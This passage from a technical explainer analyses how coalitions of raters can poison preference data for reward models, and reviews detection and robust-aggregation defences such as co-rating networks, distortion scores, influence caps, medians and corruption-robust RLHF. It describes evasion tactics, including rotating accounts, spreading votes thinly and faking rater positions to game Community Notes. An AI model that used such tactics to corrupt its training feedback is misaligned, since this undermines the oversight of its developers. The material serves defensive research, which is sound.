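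None of these methods can identify an individual member of variant A, because each member made only two target comparisons and an honest rater has a one in six chance of choosing the trait both times. But the ten members together cast 20 target votes, all for the trait. The chance that ten honest raters picked in advance would do the same is about one in 91 million.

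## Finding coordinated groups

Ten honest raters picked in advance would have only about a 1 in 91 million chance of matching variant A's record of 20 out of 20 votes for the trait. An operator who doesn't already know which ten raters to test can't use that figure, because searching the votes for a suspicious group will turn one up whether or not a coalition exists.

### Choosing a group after seeing the votes

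About 30 of the 190 honest raters in variant A will also choose the trait in both of their target comparisons, so the operator sees about 40 raters with the same record, including the ten in the coalition. About 850 million different groups of ten can be chosen from those 40 raters, and only one of them is the coalition.

The pool of 200 raters contains about 2.2 × 10^16 possible groups of ten. Even if all 200 raters were honest, about 250 million of those groups, on average, would have voted for the trait 20 times out of 20.

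An operator could correct for the search by dividing the 1% threshold by the number of possible groups. A group of ten would then need at least 47 votes, all for the trait. Variant A's coalition has only 20. Variant B's has 60, which is enough only if every honest rater has the same 40% chance of choosing the trait. If honest opinion is divided as in the earlier example, with a third of raters choosing the trait 80% of the time and the rest 20%, ten honest raters with six target comparisons each would match the coalition's record about once in 40 billion tries. Because there are 2.2 × 10^16 groups to search, finding such a match would not be evidence of coordination.

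The operator can avoid the search problem by using something other than the votes under test to pick out the group. Suppose sign-up records divide the 200 raters into 20 groups of ten. The operator runs 20 tests, so the threshold for each is 0.05%. The groups don't have to match the coalition exactly. A group with seven coalition members and three honest raters would typically vote for the trait 16 times out of 20, which has a 0.03% chance among honest raters and would be flagged. A group with only five coalition members would typically reach 14, which has a 0.6% chance and wouldn't be flagged.

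The evidence used to identify the group should also be unrelated to the raters' tastes. If it groups ten honest people who each choose the trait 80% of the time, there is about a 1% chance that all 20 of their combined votes will favor the trait. That is roughly a million times the chance for ten average raters.

Another option is to choose the group from early votes and test it on later ones. In variant A, about 86 raters choose the trait in their first target comparison, including all ten members. In their second, about 40 of the 86 choose it again. If all 86 were honest, the expected number would be 34, and chance alone would produce 40 or more over 10% of the time. With ten target comparisons each, the first five would narrow the group to the ten members and about two honest raters, and the next five would confirm the pattern. But this method would also flag honest raters with a lasting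 preference for the trait.

### Accounts that rate the same items

When raters choose which items to rate, a coalition has to rate the same items from several accounts. This overlap is visible in the log however those accounts vote, so the operator can use it to identify a group before looking at any votes.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes the usual method. The analyst links each account to the items it acted on, links accounts to each other according to how similar their items are, and looks for clusters in the resulting network. Unlike the lockstep test, this method can find accounts that act on the same items months apart.

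Whether the overlap between two raters is suspicious depends on how many items they rate and how popular those items are. Suppose 200 raters each choose 30 of the 400 items on a subject. If they choose at random, two raters will share about two items, and the chance that they share ten or more is about one in 76,000. If each rater instead takes 15 of the 30 from the same 40 popular items, two independent raters will share about six, and the chance of ten or more rises to about 3%. About 560 of the 19,900 pairs of raters would then share ten or more items without any coordination.

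Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for both factors. They count how often each account used each item and multiply the count by a weight that is larger for rare items:

weight = ln(1 + N/n)

N is the number of accounts, and n is the number of accounts that used the item. With 1,000 accounts, an item that ten accounts used has a weight of 4.6, and one that 500 used has a weight of 1.1. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weighted counts. It is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if the lists are proportional.

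The method then simulates pairs of accounts that are just as active but pick items at random, favoring popular ones. The p-value is the share of 100,000 simulated pairs that are at least as similar as the real pair, with a small adjustment that keeps it above zero. In data on a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair had one above 0.9, meaning its similarity was lower than expected for accounts that active.

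Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the method on nine sets of Twitter accounts, some of which Twitter had attributed to state-linked campaigns. The best version multiplied the p-values for shared posts, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners. Its AUC averaged about 0.75, but was close to 1 for campaigns from Venezuela and Cuba and 0.34 for one from Iran, where it generally ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's.

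These figures cover only accounts with at least ten posts of one kind and ten different items that at least ten accounts had used. About half of the campaign accounts met these criteria, compared with fewer than 4% of the others. The researchers didn't correct for testing many pairs, so the method provides a ranking but can't give the probability that an account is innocent. They caution that overlap may come from shared interests, which the simulated pairs don't have.

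The rate of agreement between two accounts is even harder to interpret. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) measured the similarity between raters who had rated at least five notes in common. The scores formed two separate peaks, which suggests distinct groups of raters with different viewpoints. Strong agreement is therefore ordinary between raters who share a viewpoint.

Selvam and colleagues describe one of X's defences for Community Notes, Correlated Rater Detection, which looks for unusual patterns in who rates the same notes. X may drop the ratings of the accounts it finds, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change substantially. Recalculating lets X protect a note without deciding whether each account did anything wrong.

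This defence works better when a coalition reuses its accounts. Ten accounts form 45 pairs, and each new note that all ten rate adds one to the number of notes each pair shares. In the simulated attack, each account also rated 100 other notes, but these don't hide the overlap because each account rated its own random sample.

A larger coalition can rotate its accounts. If it had 40 accounts and chose ten at random for each target, any two accounts would appear together on only about 6% of the targets. After ten targets, most pairs would have no targets in common, but the coalition would need four times as many accounts. Selvam and colleagues also expect that evading these filters for long would take more accounts. Their attack simulations cover only the core scoring formula, so they don't measure how many coalitions the detector would catch.

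### Measuring the distortion before looking at accounts

A coalition that rotates its accounts still has to shift the results, and Guo and colleagues look for that shift first. Their method divides the votes into contexts, such as all the ratings of one item in a given period, and measures how far each context's results depart from what the operator expects. The operator checks which accounts took part only after this step, because using the accounts' behaviour both to identify suspicious results and to decide whom to blame would be partly circular.

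The calculation has four steps. Suppose honest raters are known to choose the response with the trait 40% of the time, and 13 of the 20 votes in one context are for it.

1. Measure the distance between the observed results and the reference. For ratings on a scale, Guo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of movement along the scale needed to turn one set of results into the other. With only two outcomes, this is the difference between the two shares, here 0.65 - 0.40 = 0.25.
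2. Calculate the distance that chance would produce. Twenty honest votes rarely split exactly 8 to 12, so the average distance is above zero even without gaming.
3. Subtract the second number from the first and fix the result. The operator can't adjust it after seeing which accounts were involved.
4. Give that result to every account that voted in the context, once for each vote it cast, and add up each account's total over all contexts.

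For n votes and a reference share q, the distance expected by chance is:

b = sum over k from 0 to n of |k/n - q| × P(k votes for the trait)

P comes from the binomial distribution. With n = 20 and q = 0.4, b is 0.086, so the evidence from this context is 0.25 - 0.086 = 0.164. If nine of the 20 votes had been for the trait, the distance would have been 0.05 and the evidence -0.036.

Raw distances are never negative, so without the subtraction every account's total would rise with each vote, and the busiest honest raters would look the most suspicious. In a simulation with no coalition, Guo and colleagues found that the distance averaged 0.045 per period before the subtraction and almost exactly zero after it.

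An account that votes once in each of six contexts as distorted as this one has a total of 0.98, about six times the typical chance variation for six honest contexts. An account that votes in one such context and five ordinary ones will usually total about 0.16, which is about the size of the chance variation. The method therefore depends on accounts voting in distorted contexts repeatedly. One such vote is very weak evidence, because the seven raters who voted against the trait in this context receive the same 0.164 as the 13 who voted for it.

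### Tests on Amazon reviews

To test the method, Guo and colleagues planted false ratings in real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, using 2,000 products in each run. The first 120 reviews of each product helped set its reference. In a later block of 30 reviews, they changed six ratings to five stars. They assigned these 12,000 false ratings to invented accounts, sometimes one rating per account and sometimes as many as 16. Only the assignment varied, so the distortion of each product's ratings stayed the same.

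| Ratings per planted account | Planted accounts | AUC of the evidence score | AUC of a simple activity count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 750 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

The evidence score improves steadily with account reuse, as the theory predicts. But simply counting reviews works far better here, because real reviewers rarely reviewed more than one of the chosen products, so an operator who faced only this attack would not need the new method.

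A second experiment removed that shortcut. Each planted account had eight ratings and an imaginary twin that held the same eight places in the unaltered data, with the same products and dates, so activity counts could do no better than chance. The evidence score had an AUC of 0.744. The researchers calculated that figure by comparing each block with its unaltered version, which a real operator wouldn't have. When they scored the altered and unaltered data separately, as an operator would, and then compared the twins, the AUC was 0.755.

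In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed the planted accounts with about 1.68 million real ones. To find half of the planted accounts, an investigator would have to inspect 5,144 accounts ranked by evidence score, compared with 907 ranked by activity. The evidence score was more useful among equally active accounts. A typical planted account ranked above about 93% of the real accounts that also had eight reviews.

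Guo and colleagues also combined the evidence score with co-activity. They compared each account with every other account, counted the items the two shared beyond the first, and added up the counts. In a fixed team of six that reviews the same eight products, each member shares seven products beyond the first with each of five partners, for a score of 35.

They tested the combination on a mixture of two kinds of planted account. One kind gave distorted ratings but had no regular partners, so co-activity couldn't detect it. The other worked in fixed teams but gave undistorted ratings, so the evidence score couldn't detect it. On the mixture, the evidence score had an AUC of 0.624 and co-activity had 0.750. Putting the two scores on a common scale and adding them gave an AUC of 0.874.

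Part of that improvement comes from the design, since each score could detect only half of the planted accounts. The teams with undistorted ratings also counted as correct detections. In paid annotation, colleagues who work through the same batches would look the same as these teams, so an operator would want signs of distortion before treating a regular team as a coalition.

Results for electronics were similar, with an AUC of 0.794 against matched accounts and 0.895 for the combined score. But every coalition in these tests was artificial, and the false ratings followed a fixed plan. Guo and colleagues note that campaigns that choose their targets in response to the detector need a separate test.

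### One-off attacks and wrong references

In the first row of the table, a coalition uses each account only once. The products' ratings are just as distorted as in the other rows, but the method can't distinguish the planted accounts from real ones. It therefore misses one-off campaigns, disposable accounts, and accounts whose votes the operator can't link to one another. Guo and colleagues exclude these cases from the method's scope because, they argue, someone who pays for accounts usually has a reason to reuse them. That reasoning is much weaker on a site where new accounts are free.

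The method also relies heavily on the reference. With 60 past reviews per product instead of 120, the AUC against matched accounts fell from 0.744 to 0.618. More history won't help if honest opinion has changed. Ordinary change over time produced more apparent distortion than the planted attack did. In later Amazon reviews that the researchers hadn't altered, the average evidence per block was 0.104, even after they allowed for uncertainty in the reference, while the attack added only 0.076 to the average block it altered.

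The same thing could happen in the worked example if honest support for the trait rises from 40% to 50% while the reference stays at 40%. Each context of 20 honest votes then adds about 0.035 of evidence on average. An enthusiast who votes in 30 of these contexts accumulates about 1.06, more than the coalition account that voted in six badly distorted ones. An up-to-date solicited sample could supply a better reference if it has enough votes on the subject.

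Some attacks bring the results closer to the reference. Suppose the honest raters in one context support the trait 30% of the time, and a coalition raises the share to the reference value of 40%. The distance is then zero and the evidence is -0.086, so the coalition members look less suspicious for having taken part. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect in a set of products whose recent reviews included at least nine ratings below five stars. Changing three ratings to five stars brought many products closer to their usual scores, and the AUC fell to 0.182. The AUC rose to 0.514 with six changes and 0.838 with nine.

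### From product reviews to comparisons

The method can't treat each pair of responses as its own context, because most pairs receive only one or two votes. If a context has a single vote and the reference is 40%, the distance expected by chance is 0.48. A vote for the trait produces evidence of 0.12, and a vote against it produces -0.08. The evidence depends entirely on one rater's choice, so each rater's total reflects only how often that rater voted for the trait, and the operator is again testing raters one at a time.

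Co-rating has the same difficulty. Silva and colleagues ignore any item that fewer than ten accounts have used, which would exclude nearly every comparison.

As with lockstep voting, the remedy is to group many pairs by topic or trait. An operator concerned about flattery could collect all the comparisons in which only one response flatters the user, and record whether that response won. Such a group fits Guo and colleagues' definition of a context, which can be "an item, query, region, or content stream". But their experiments used star ratings and simulated numerical data, so their results for reviews may not carry over to preference comparisons.

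To group the pairs, a person or a classifier has to decide which response has the trait. Both that decision and the choice of topics have to come before anyone sees the votes, or the operator could draw the groups so that a suspected rater looks guilty. Trying 50 ways of grouping the pairs and keeping the most alarming one would bring back the problem of choosing a group after the fact.

A single reference share may also be wrong for a mixed group of pairs. If the flattering responses in one week are more accurate than usual, honest raters will choose them more often. The operator could instead use a reward model trained on votes from a trusted source to predict the honest result for each pair. The average of these predictions would be the reference, though any errors in them would appear as distortion.

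For votes on two language models, such as those on Chatbot Arena, the operator can group comparisons by the pair of models involved. This avoids having to label traits, though the honest result still depends on what users ask. Guo and colleagues also found that, with star ratings, the method detected attacks that left a product's average unchanged but pushed ratings towards the extremes. That finding has no equivalent here because a vote between two responses has no extremes, so the operator can measure only the share of votes for each side.

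The operator also has to decide how many votes go into each context. One vote can change the distance by 0.5 in a group of two but by at most 0.05 in a group of 20, so no rater in the larger group has much influence over their own evidence. When Guo and colleagues left each account's own rating out of the calculation, the AUC against matched accounts rose from 0.744 to 0.779. Very large groups also have a drawback, because if all votes on flattery form one context, every rater who has judged flattery gets the same evidence per vote.

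In variant B, how easily a coalition can be detected depends heavily on how it spreads its votes. The 440 target votes could arrive in 22 batches of 20. If the coalition puts its 60 votes into five of those batches, the share of votes for the trait in those five rises to about 76%, and each vote there adds about 0.27 to a rater's evidence total. A coalition member's total is then about 1.6, while an honest rater with two target votes averages about 0.06, so the two are easy to tell apart.

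If the coalition spreads its votes evenly over all 22 batches, each vote scores about 0.02. Each member then totals about 0.12 and each honest rater about 0.04. Members also make three times as many target comparisons as honest raters, so the method adds nothing to a simple count of those comparisons.

Variant A is harder still because the operator assigns items at random, so overlap between raters can't reveal a plan. All raters also see the distorted subject equally often. Guo and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a coalition was active in every period and participated as often as honest accounts. The results were still visibly distorted, but the AUC for identifying accounts was 0.507. When the same coalition was active in only 70% of periods, and so had to concentrate its votes, the AUC was 0.994.

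In variant A, the operator would need evidence from outside the voting records to identify the ten raters, such as shared devices or payment details. Without it, the operator may be able to show that something distorted the votes on flattery, but has no grounds for singling out any account.

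## Aggregating so that a minority has limited influence

An operator who can't tell from the voting records which accounts are gaming the feedback can still protect the reward model by combining votes with a rule that limits how far a small group can move the scores. But every such rule also weakens some honest votes, and several work only under conditions that preference data rarely meet.

### Capping each rater's votes

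An influence cap limits how far one rater can move the pooled result. The simplest version counts at most two target votes per rater. In variants B and C of the worked example, the ten coalition members would then have a total of 20 votes, and the pooled share for the trait would fall from 48% in B and 66% in C to 43%, the same as under random assignment.

These figures assume that every honest rater makes exactly two target comparisons. If the counts vary as in the earlier example, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, the cap discards about 169 of the 380 honest votes. The coalition's 20 votes then carry more weight, and the pooled share is 45%. A cap of four would keep about 305 honest votes, but variant B's share would be 47%, barely below the uncapped 48%.

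The operator can keep the extra votes by giving each vote less weight. If someone makes eight target comparisons, each vote can count for a quarter, so together they count as two. This gives a less noisy result than picking two of the eight at random.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one subject. With separate caps for flattery about poems and flattery about business plans, a coalition can cast two votes on each. A single cap on a broad subject prevents this, but it takes more influence away from honest specialists, whose votes the operator may most want to keep on medical questions.

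A per-account cap fails when accounts are cheap. If all 380 honest votes counted, 38 accounts with two votes each could tie the contest. With the wider spread of honest counts, the cap leaves 84 honest votes for the trait and 127 against it, so 22 accounts are enough to win. Those accounts would cost $66 at the $3 each that Selvam and colleagues estimated.

### Medians and trimmed means

Another approach is to calculate how often each rater chose the trait and take the median. A rater who always chooses the trait then has no more effect on the result than one who chooses it slightly more often than the median.

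If each rater sees two target comparisons, their share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If honest raters choose the trait 40% of the time, about 36% of them have a share of 0%, 48% a share of 50%, and 16% a share of 100%. The median is therefore 50%. Adding the ten coalition members doesn't change it, and it would take about 130 members to do so.

The median limits the coalition's influence but also discards the input of the honest 40%. It produces a tie between responses with and without the trait, an outcome a coalition would otherwise need 76 votes to achieve.

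More votes per rater would solve this problem. If each rater judges ten target comparisons, the median is 40% with or without the coalition, while the pooled share is 43% with it. But ten per rater requires 2,000 target comparisons instead of 400.

Extra votes don't help if honest opinion is divided. In the earlier case, where a third of honest raters choose the trait 80% of the time and the rest choose it 20% of the time, the average is still 40%, but the median over raters with ten target comparisons each is 30%. The median gives too little weight to a large minority with a strong preference, because it ignores how far those raters' shares are from the middle.

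A trimmed mean drops the raters with the highest and lowest shares and averages the rest. When each rater has two target comparisons, this offers no protection. If the operator drops 5% of raters at each end, the coalition raises the trimmed mean from 38.9% to 42.2%, slightly more than it raises the ordinary mean. About 30 honest raters also chose the trait both times, so removing ten people from the top doesn't remove the coalition's effect.

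*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, including Condorcet-consistent ones. If one response beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, a Condorcet-consistent rule always picks it.

A majority vote gives less protection against a coalition when each pair has few votes. Suppose three random raters judge each target comparison, and the operator keeps only the majority's choice. Without a coalition, the trait wins 35% of these majorities. If 5% of the raters belong to the coalition, the trait wins 40%. The shift is about four percentage points before rounding, compared with three if the operator had pooled the votes.

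### Subjects with hardly any votes

An ordinary median also fails when no honest rater has judged an item, because a single malicious rater can then choose the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case by guaranteeing that removing any one rater changes an item's score by at most a chosen amount L. F malicious raters can therefore move the score by at most F × L.

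One of their tools is a regularised median. It picks the score z that minimises:

z²/(2L) + sum of |z - each voter's score|

The second term alone gives the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and it takes several votes to overcome that pull. Suppose L is 0.1 and one voter gives an otherwise unrated item a score of 5. The ordinary median is 5, but the regularised median is 0.1.

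The same limit applies to honest voters. If they all give an item a score of 2, it takes 20 of them to bring the result up to 2, or 40 if L is 0.05.

The full method, called Mehestan, also adjusts for differences in how voters use the scale by comparing their scores on the same items. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and clearly helped when some voters were malicious. When votes were very sparse, a simpler method did better than Mehestan because too few voters had scored the same items.

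Allouah and colleagues worked with numerical scores and left the link to rankings for later research. When people vote between two responses, one can code each vote as 1 if it is for the trait and -1 if it is against. The regularised median is then L times the number of votes for minus the number against, as long as the result stays between -1 and 1. In the earlier example of a minor political party, the 12 to 18 split gives -0.6 when L is 0.1, and the same six coalition votes would still produce a tie.

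The method is more useful on a subject that no honest rater has judged. Six coalition votes would give that subject a score of 0.6, whereas the Bradley-Terry model without such restraint would push the score difference towards infinity, because one side won every time.

### Making misreporting unprofitable

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods lack this property, using an example with two raters and two responses. Suppose the responses differ in accuracy and friendliness:

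| | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response b | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose there are two raters, one who values only accuracy and one who values only friendliness. If both report honestly, response a has the higher average value, 0.5 against 0.375. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as he likes accuracy. His reported value for response a falls to zero, so response b has the higher average, 0.375 against 0.25. His true value for the chosen response rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the two raters' average true value falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

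Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one strategic rater in a pool of any size can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. That rater exaggerates a preference about a feature no other rater cares about, so no opposing preferences cancel it. This is a worst-case result for a method that averages estimates of what each rater values, and it is weak evidence of how much damage a typical strategic rater would do.

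In the worst case, any method that fully protects against strategic misreporting (a strategyproof method) can do k times worse than the best possible outcome, where k is the number of raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options, even if the raters prefer others.

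A rule can avoid a fixed dictator by choosing one at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method. In the worked example, the randomly chosen rater belongs to the coalition 5% of the time, and raters outside the coalition choose the trait 40% of the time. The chance of choosing the trait is 43%, as it was with the cap, but one person's taste decides each outcome.

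Most research therefore settles for limiting what a rater can gain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves such a limit for a method that gives groups influence in proportion to their size. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is the estimate that makes a rater's votes most probable:

1. Estimate how much weight each rater gives to each feature of a response, using only that rater's votes.
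2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, which gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Choose the model whose answers score best under the least favourable of these medians.

A rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of votes per rater. Quadrupling the votes per rater therefore halves this limit. The limit also depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover the answers that the model might give.

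The limit on the loss in quality, leaving out constants and coverage, is:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With one feature, 200 raters and 100 votes each, the terms are 0.07 and 20. An upper limit of about 20 on the loss is uninformative when feature weights are around 1. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take four million votes per rater. The method may do much better in practice than this limit, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of this size.

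The proof also assumes that a response's value is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can change each feature without affecting the others. Real features tend to be connected. For example, a more thorough answer is usually longer. The proof covers only what one rater can gain by changing their own votes, not what a coalition can gain when its members change their votes together.

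### Assuming that a certain share of the data is bad

Some methods work regardless of why votes are false, provided there aren't too many of them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can change any part of a share ε of the comparisons, including the responses themselves. The proposed method fits the reward model to the share 1 - ε of comparisons that it fits best. It alternates between dropping the least likely votes and refitting the scores until another round brings almost no improvement.

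The error grows with ε at a rate that depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the range of possible responses. With good coverage everywhere, the error is almost proportional to ε. Under two weaker conditions, it grows as √ε or ε^(1/4). If the corrupted share falls from 5% to 1%, these limits on the error shrink by factors of about 5, 2.2 and 1.5, so even a small amount of corruption can leave a large error when coverage is poor.

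In variant B, the coalition's 60 votes are 0.3% of the dataset. Suppose the operator knows this and drops the 0.3% of votes with the lowest predicted probability. A target vote for the trait has a predicted probability of 48%, because the coalition has already moved the scores. If honest raters split 70 to 30 on other subjects, their minority votes have a predicted probability of 30%, so all 60 dropped votes would come from honest raters on those subjects.

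Trimming the target comparisons separately works much better in variant B. The 60 least likely votes are all for the trait, so dropping them restores support to the honest 40%. But if the operator trims the same share, 14%, when there is no coalition, support for the trait falls from 40% to 30%. In variant C, most votes are for the trait, so the best-fitting votes are all for it and the method would discard every vote against it.

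Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the votes and give each one a correction term δ. The chance that the recorded winner w beats the loser l becomes:

P(w beats l) = σ(r_w - r_l + δ)

Here σ is the same curve as before. A penalty λ on each δ keeps most of them at zero, and the best value has an exact formula:

δ = max(ln(1/λ - 1) - (r_w - r_l), 0)

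If λ is 0.6, for example, δ is positive only when the scores give the recorded vote a probability below 40%, and it raises that probability to 40%. This caps each vote's influence on the scores at λ, because that influence equals 1 minus the vote's predicted probability in the Bradley-Terry model.

With λ at 0.6, the correction leaves variant B at 48%, because no target vote has a probability below 40%. In variant C, it weakens the honest votes against the trait and raises the trait's share from 66% to 70%. It would also turn an honest 70–30 split into about 74–26.

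Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be about as accurate as one learned from clean data if the number of corrupted votes grows more slowly than the dataset. A coalition that stays at 5% of the raters doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1, which makes every δ zero. Its guarantee applies equally to a standard fit, so it isn't evidence that the correction helps.

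Bukharin and colleagues tested the correction by applying it to DPO on two public datasets and having another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compare the answers with those of the original model. The corrected version won 64% of the time on dialogue and 62% on summaries, while ordinary DPO won 60% and 58%. The correction gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue votes and 10.8% of the summary votes. Claude agreed with these votes less often than with the others, which could reflect either carelessness or honest disagreement.

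The researchers also added random errors to these datasets, but didn't test a coalition. They came closer to an attack in a simulated robot task, where they reversed the votes on the pairs with the clearest differences. With about a quarter of the votes reversed, one robot performed poorly under both methods. It reached 21% of the performance it would have had with the true reward under the researchers' method, and 9% under standard training.

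Random errors are a mild test of an aggregation method because they partly cancel out. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the votes at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A method that withstands random swaps may still fail against a coalition whose members all vote for the same side on one subject.

### Limiting the weight of certain comparisons

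A few false votes can do lasting damage to a system that keeps learning as votes arrive. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives cases where pooling all feedback equally multiplies the effect of corruption by the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, 20 units of corruption over 10,000 rounds would cause a total loss of about 2,000.

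Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid this multiplication by giving less weight to comparisons the system is uncertain about. Their limit on the loss has one part for clean data and another proportional to the number of false votes. The weighting could help with obscure subjects, where a coalition faces few honest votes, but the system would also learn more slowly from honest raters there.

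For DPO, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* removes the K comparisons that would do the most damage if someone reversed them, where K is the largest number of false votes the operator expects. In the simplified model the paper studies, the possible damage depends only on how different the two responses are, so the operator can calculate it before training without looking at which response won. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

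Removing comparisons between very different responses treats honest dissenters fairly, because it doesn't depend on how anyone voted. But those comparisons can be the most informative, and a coalition can still use the comparisons that remain.

The paper separates the error that the defence causes on clean data from the error caused by the false votes that remain. Suppose 100 of 20,000 comparisons have an impact of 2 and the rest have an impact of 0.5. Without a defence, 100 false votes can shift the average training signal by at most 0.01. Removing the 100 high-impact comparisons reduces that maximum to about 0.0025, but the paper's general limit on the error from removing them is 0.0125. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the defence is worth using, though the true error may be much smaller. In the experiments, removal helped most when the false votes were concentrated on high-impact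 comparisons.

### Using a few trusted judgements

Methods that learn from votes alone all have trouble once a coalition holds the majority on a subject, as in variant C. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that an operator can overcome even a hostile majority by judging a small number of items itself. In the paper's setting, raters score items instead of comparing them, and the aim is to select the best ones.

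The method looks for large groups of raters who rank items in a similar way. Two raters rarely judge the same items, so it uses patterns across the whole set of ratings. If a share α of the raters is reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. The operator then judges a few random items and keeps the group ranking that best matches those judgements.

When most raters are unreliable, the operator needs its own judgements. Without them, a coalition could copy the reliable raters' pattern of agreement but attach it to the wrong items, and the operator couldn't tell from the ratings which group was honest.

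The number of trusted judgements needed doesn't grow with the number of raters. If the operator wants the best half of the items and accepts an average quality loss of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the main term in the formula for trusted judgements is 50. The main term for ratings per rater is much larger, at about 1,460 if 95% of raters are reliable and about 156,000 if 20% are. Steinhardt and colleagues think these figures for raters are probably higher than necessary.

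The operator must also assign items at random, and the reliable raters must make independent errors and broadly agree with the operator about which items are better. That last condition is awkward for preferences because the method recovers what the operator considers good, so an honest rater whose tastes differ from the operator's counts as unreliable.

A small trusted sample can be useful even without the full method. If 50 trusted judgements of target comparisons split like those of honest raters, about 40% will favour the trait, with a standard error of seven percentage points. That sample would be enough to question the 66% in variant C, but not the 48% in variant B.

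### Requiring agreement between camps

To find notes with support from people who usually disagree, Community Notes predicts each rating from this formula:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The average rating is μ, and i_u measures how generous rater u is. The rater's position, f_u, comes from past ratings and usually reflects political leaning. The note's position is f_n, and i_n measures the support for the note that these positions don't explain. X shows a note as helpful only if i_n is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

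Fitting a note is like drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the raters' positions along the horizontal axis. The slope is f_n, and i_n is the line's height at position 0 minus μ and i_u. Suppose half the raters are at position 1, half are at -1, and μ and i_u add up to 0.4. If everyone rates the note helpful, the line is flat at 1 and i_n is 0.6. If only the raters at position 1 find it helpful, the line rises from 0 at position -1 to 1 at position 1. Its height at position 0 is then 0.5, so i_n is 0.1.

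If only people at position 1 rate the note, and all find it helpful, many lines fit their ratings equally well. The system penalises large values, so it splits the rating between i_n and f_n. With equal penalties, each would be about 0.3, which is too low for the note to be displayed, however many people at that position support it.

A coalition can exploit this method by preparing accounts that seem to disagree, because an account's rating history determines its position. Selvam and colleagues simulated such a coalition with 100 accounts, whose positions ranged from -0.4 to 0.4. They then calculated how many extra ratings would push a note over the threshold.

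| Notes with i_n below | Share needing fewer than ten ratings, positions from -0.4 to 0.4 | The same, positions from -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| -0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure for below-median notes is therefore based on a wider range of positions than the simulated accounts reached. For the range they reached, the figure is 7.0%. Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise i_n, because an extreme rating can tilt the line and lift its centre.

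These results apply only to the core formula. They leave out X's detection of accounts that rate the same notes, its check on the most active raters, and its requirement for at least four helpful ratings from each side. They also leave out the extra ratings that a note attracts once people can see it. But the calculation added one rating at a time, and a better plan might need fewer ratings. Four of the seven researchers work for xAI and so have an interest in how safe the system appears, although outsiders can check the results against X's public data.

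A similar rule for reward models would need raters with known positions and enough votes from each camp on the same subject. Suppose the honest raters in the worked example form two equal camps, and both choose the trait 40% of the time. If the coalition in variant C comes entirely from one camp, that camp's share rises to 77%. The centre of the line is then 58%, lower than the pooled 66% but still a win for the trait. If the coalition has members in both camps, the centre is 66% and the rule offers no protection. Coalition members who vote honestly on other subjects may be spread across the camps without planning to be.

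Taking the lower of the two camps' shares would bring a one-sided coalition's result back to 40%, but it would let either camp block a trait the other wants. It could also reward misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, which aims for the best outcome for the worst-off raters, isn't strategyproof either.

Requiring agreement also leaves many items undecided, which is a bigger problem for a reward model than for fact-checking notes. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 88% of 1.85 million notes still needed more ratings, and only 8% had helpful status.

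### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main assumption | Protection | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence cap | Accounts are hard to obtain | A fixed limit on each account's votes on a subject | Honest specialists lose influence |
| Median over raters | Most raters are honest and have judged the subject many times | A small coalition barely moves the result | Coarse results with few votes, and too little weight for a large minority |
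| Regularised median (Allouah and colleagues) | Few malicious voters per item | F voters move a score by at most F × L | More honest votes needed to move a score |
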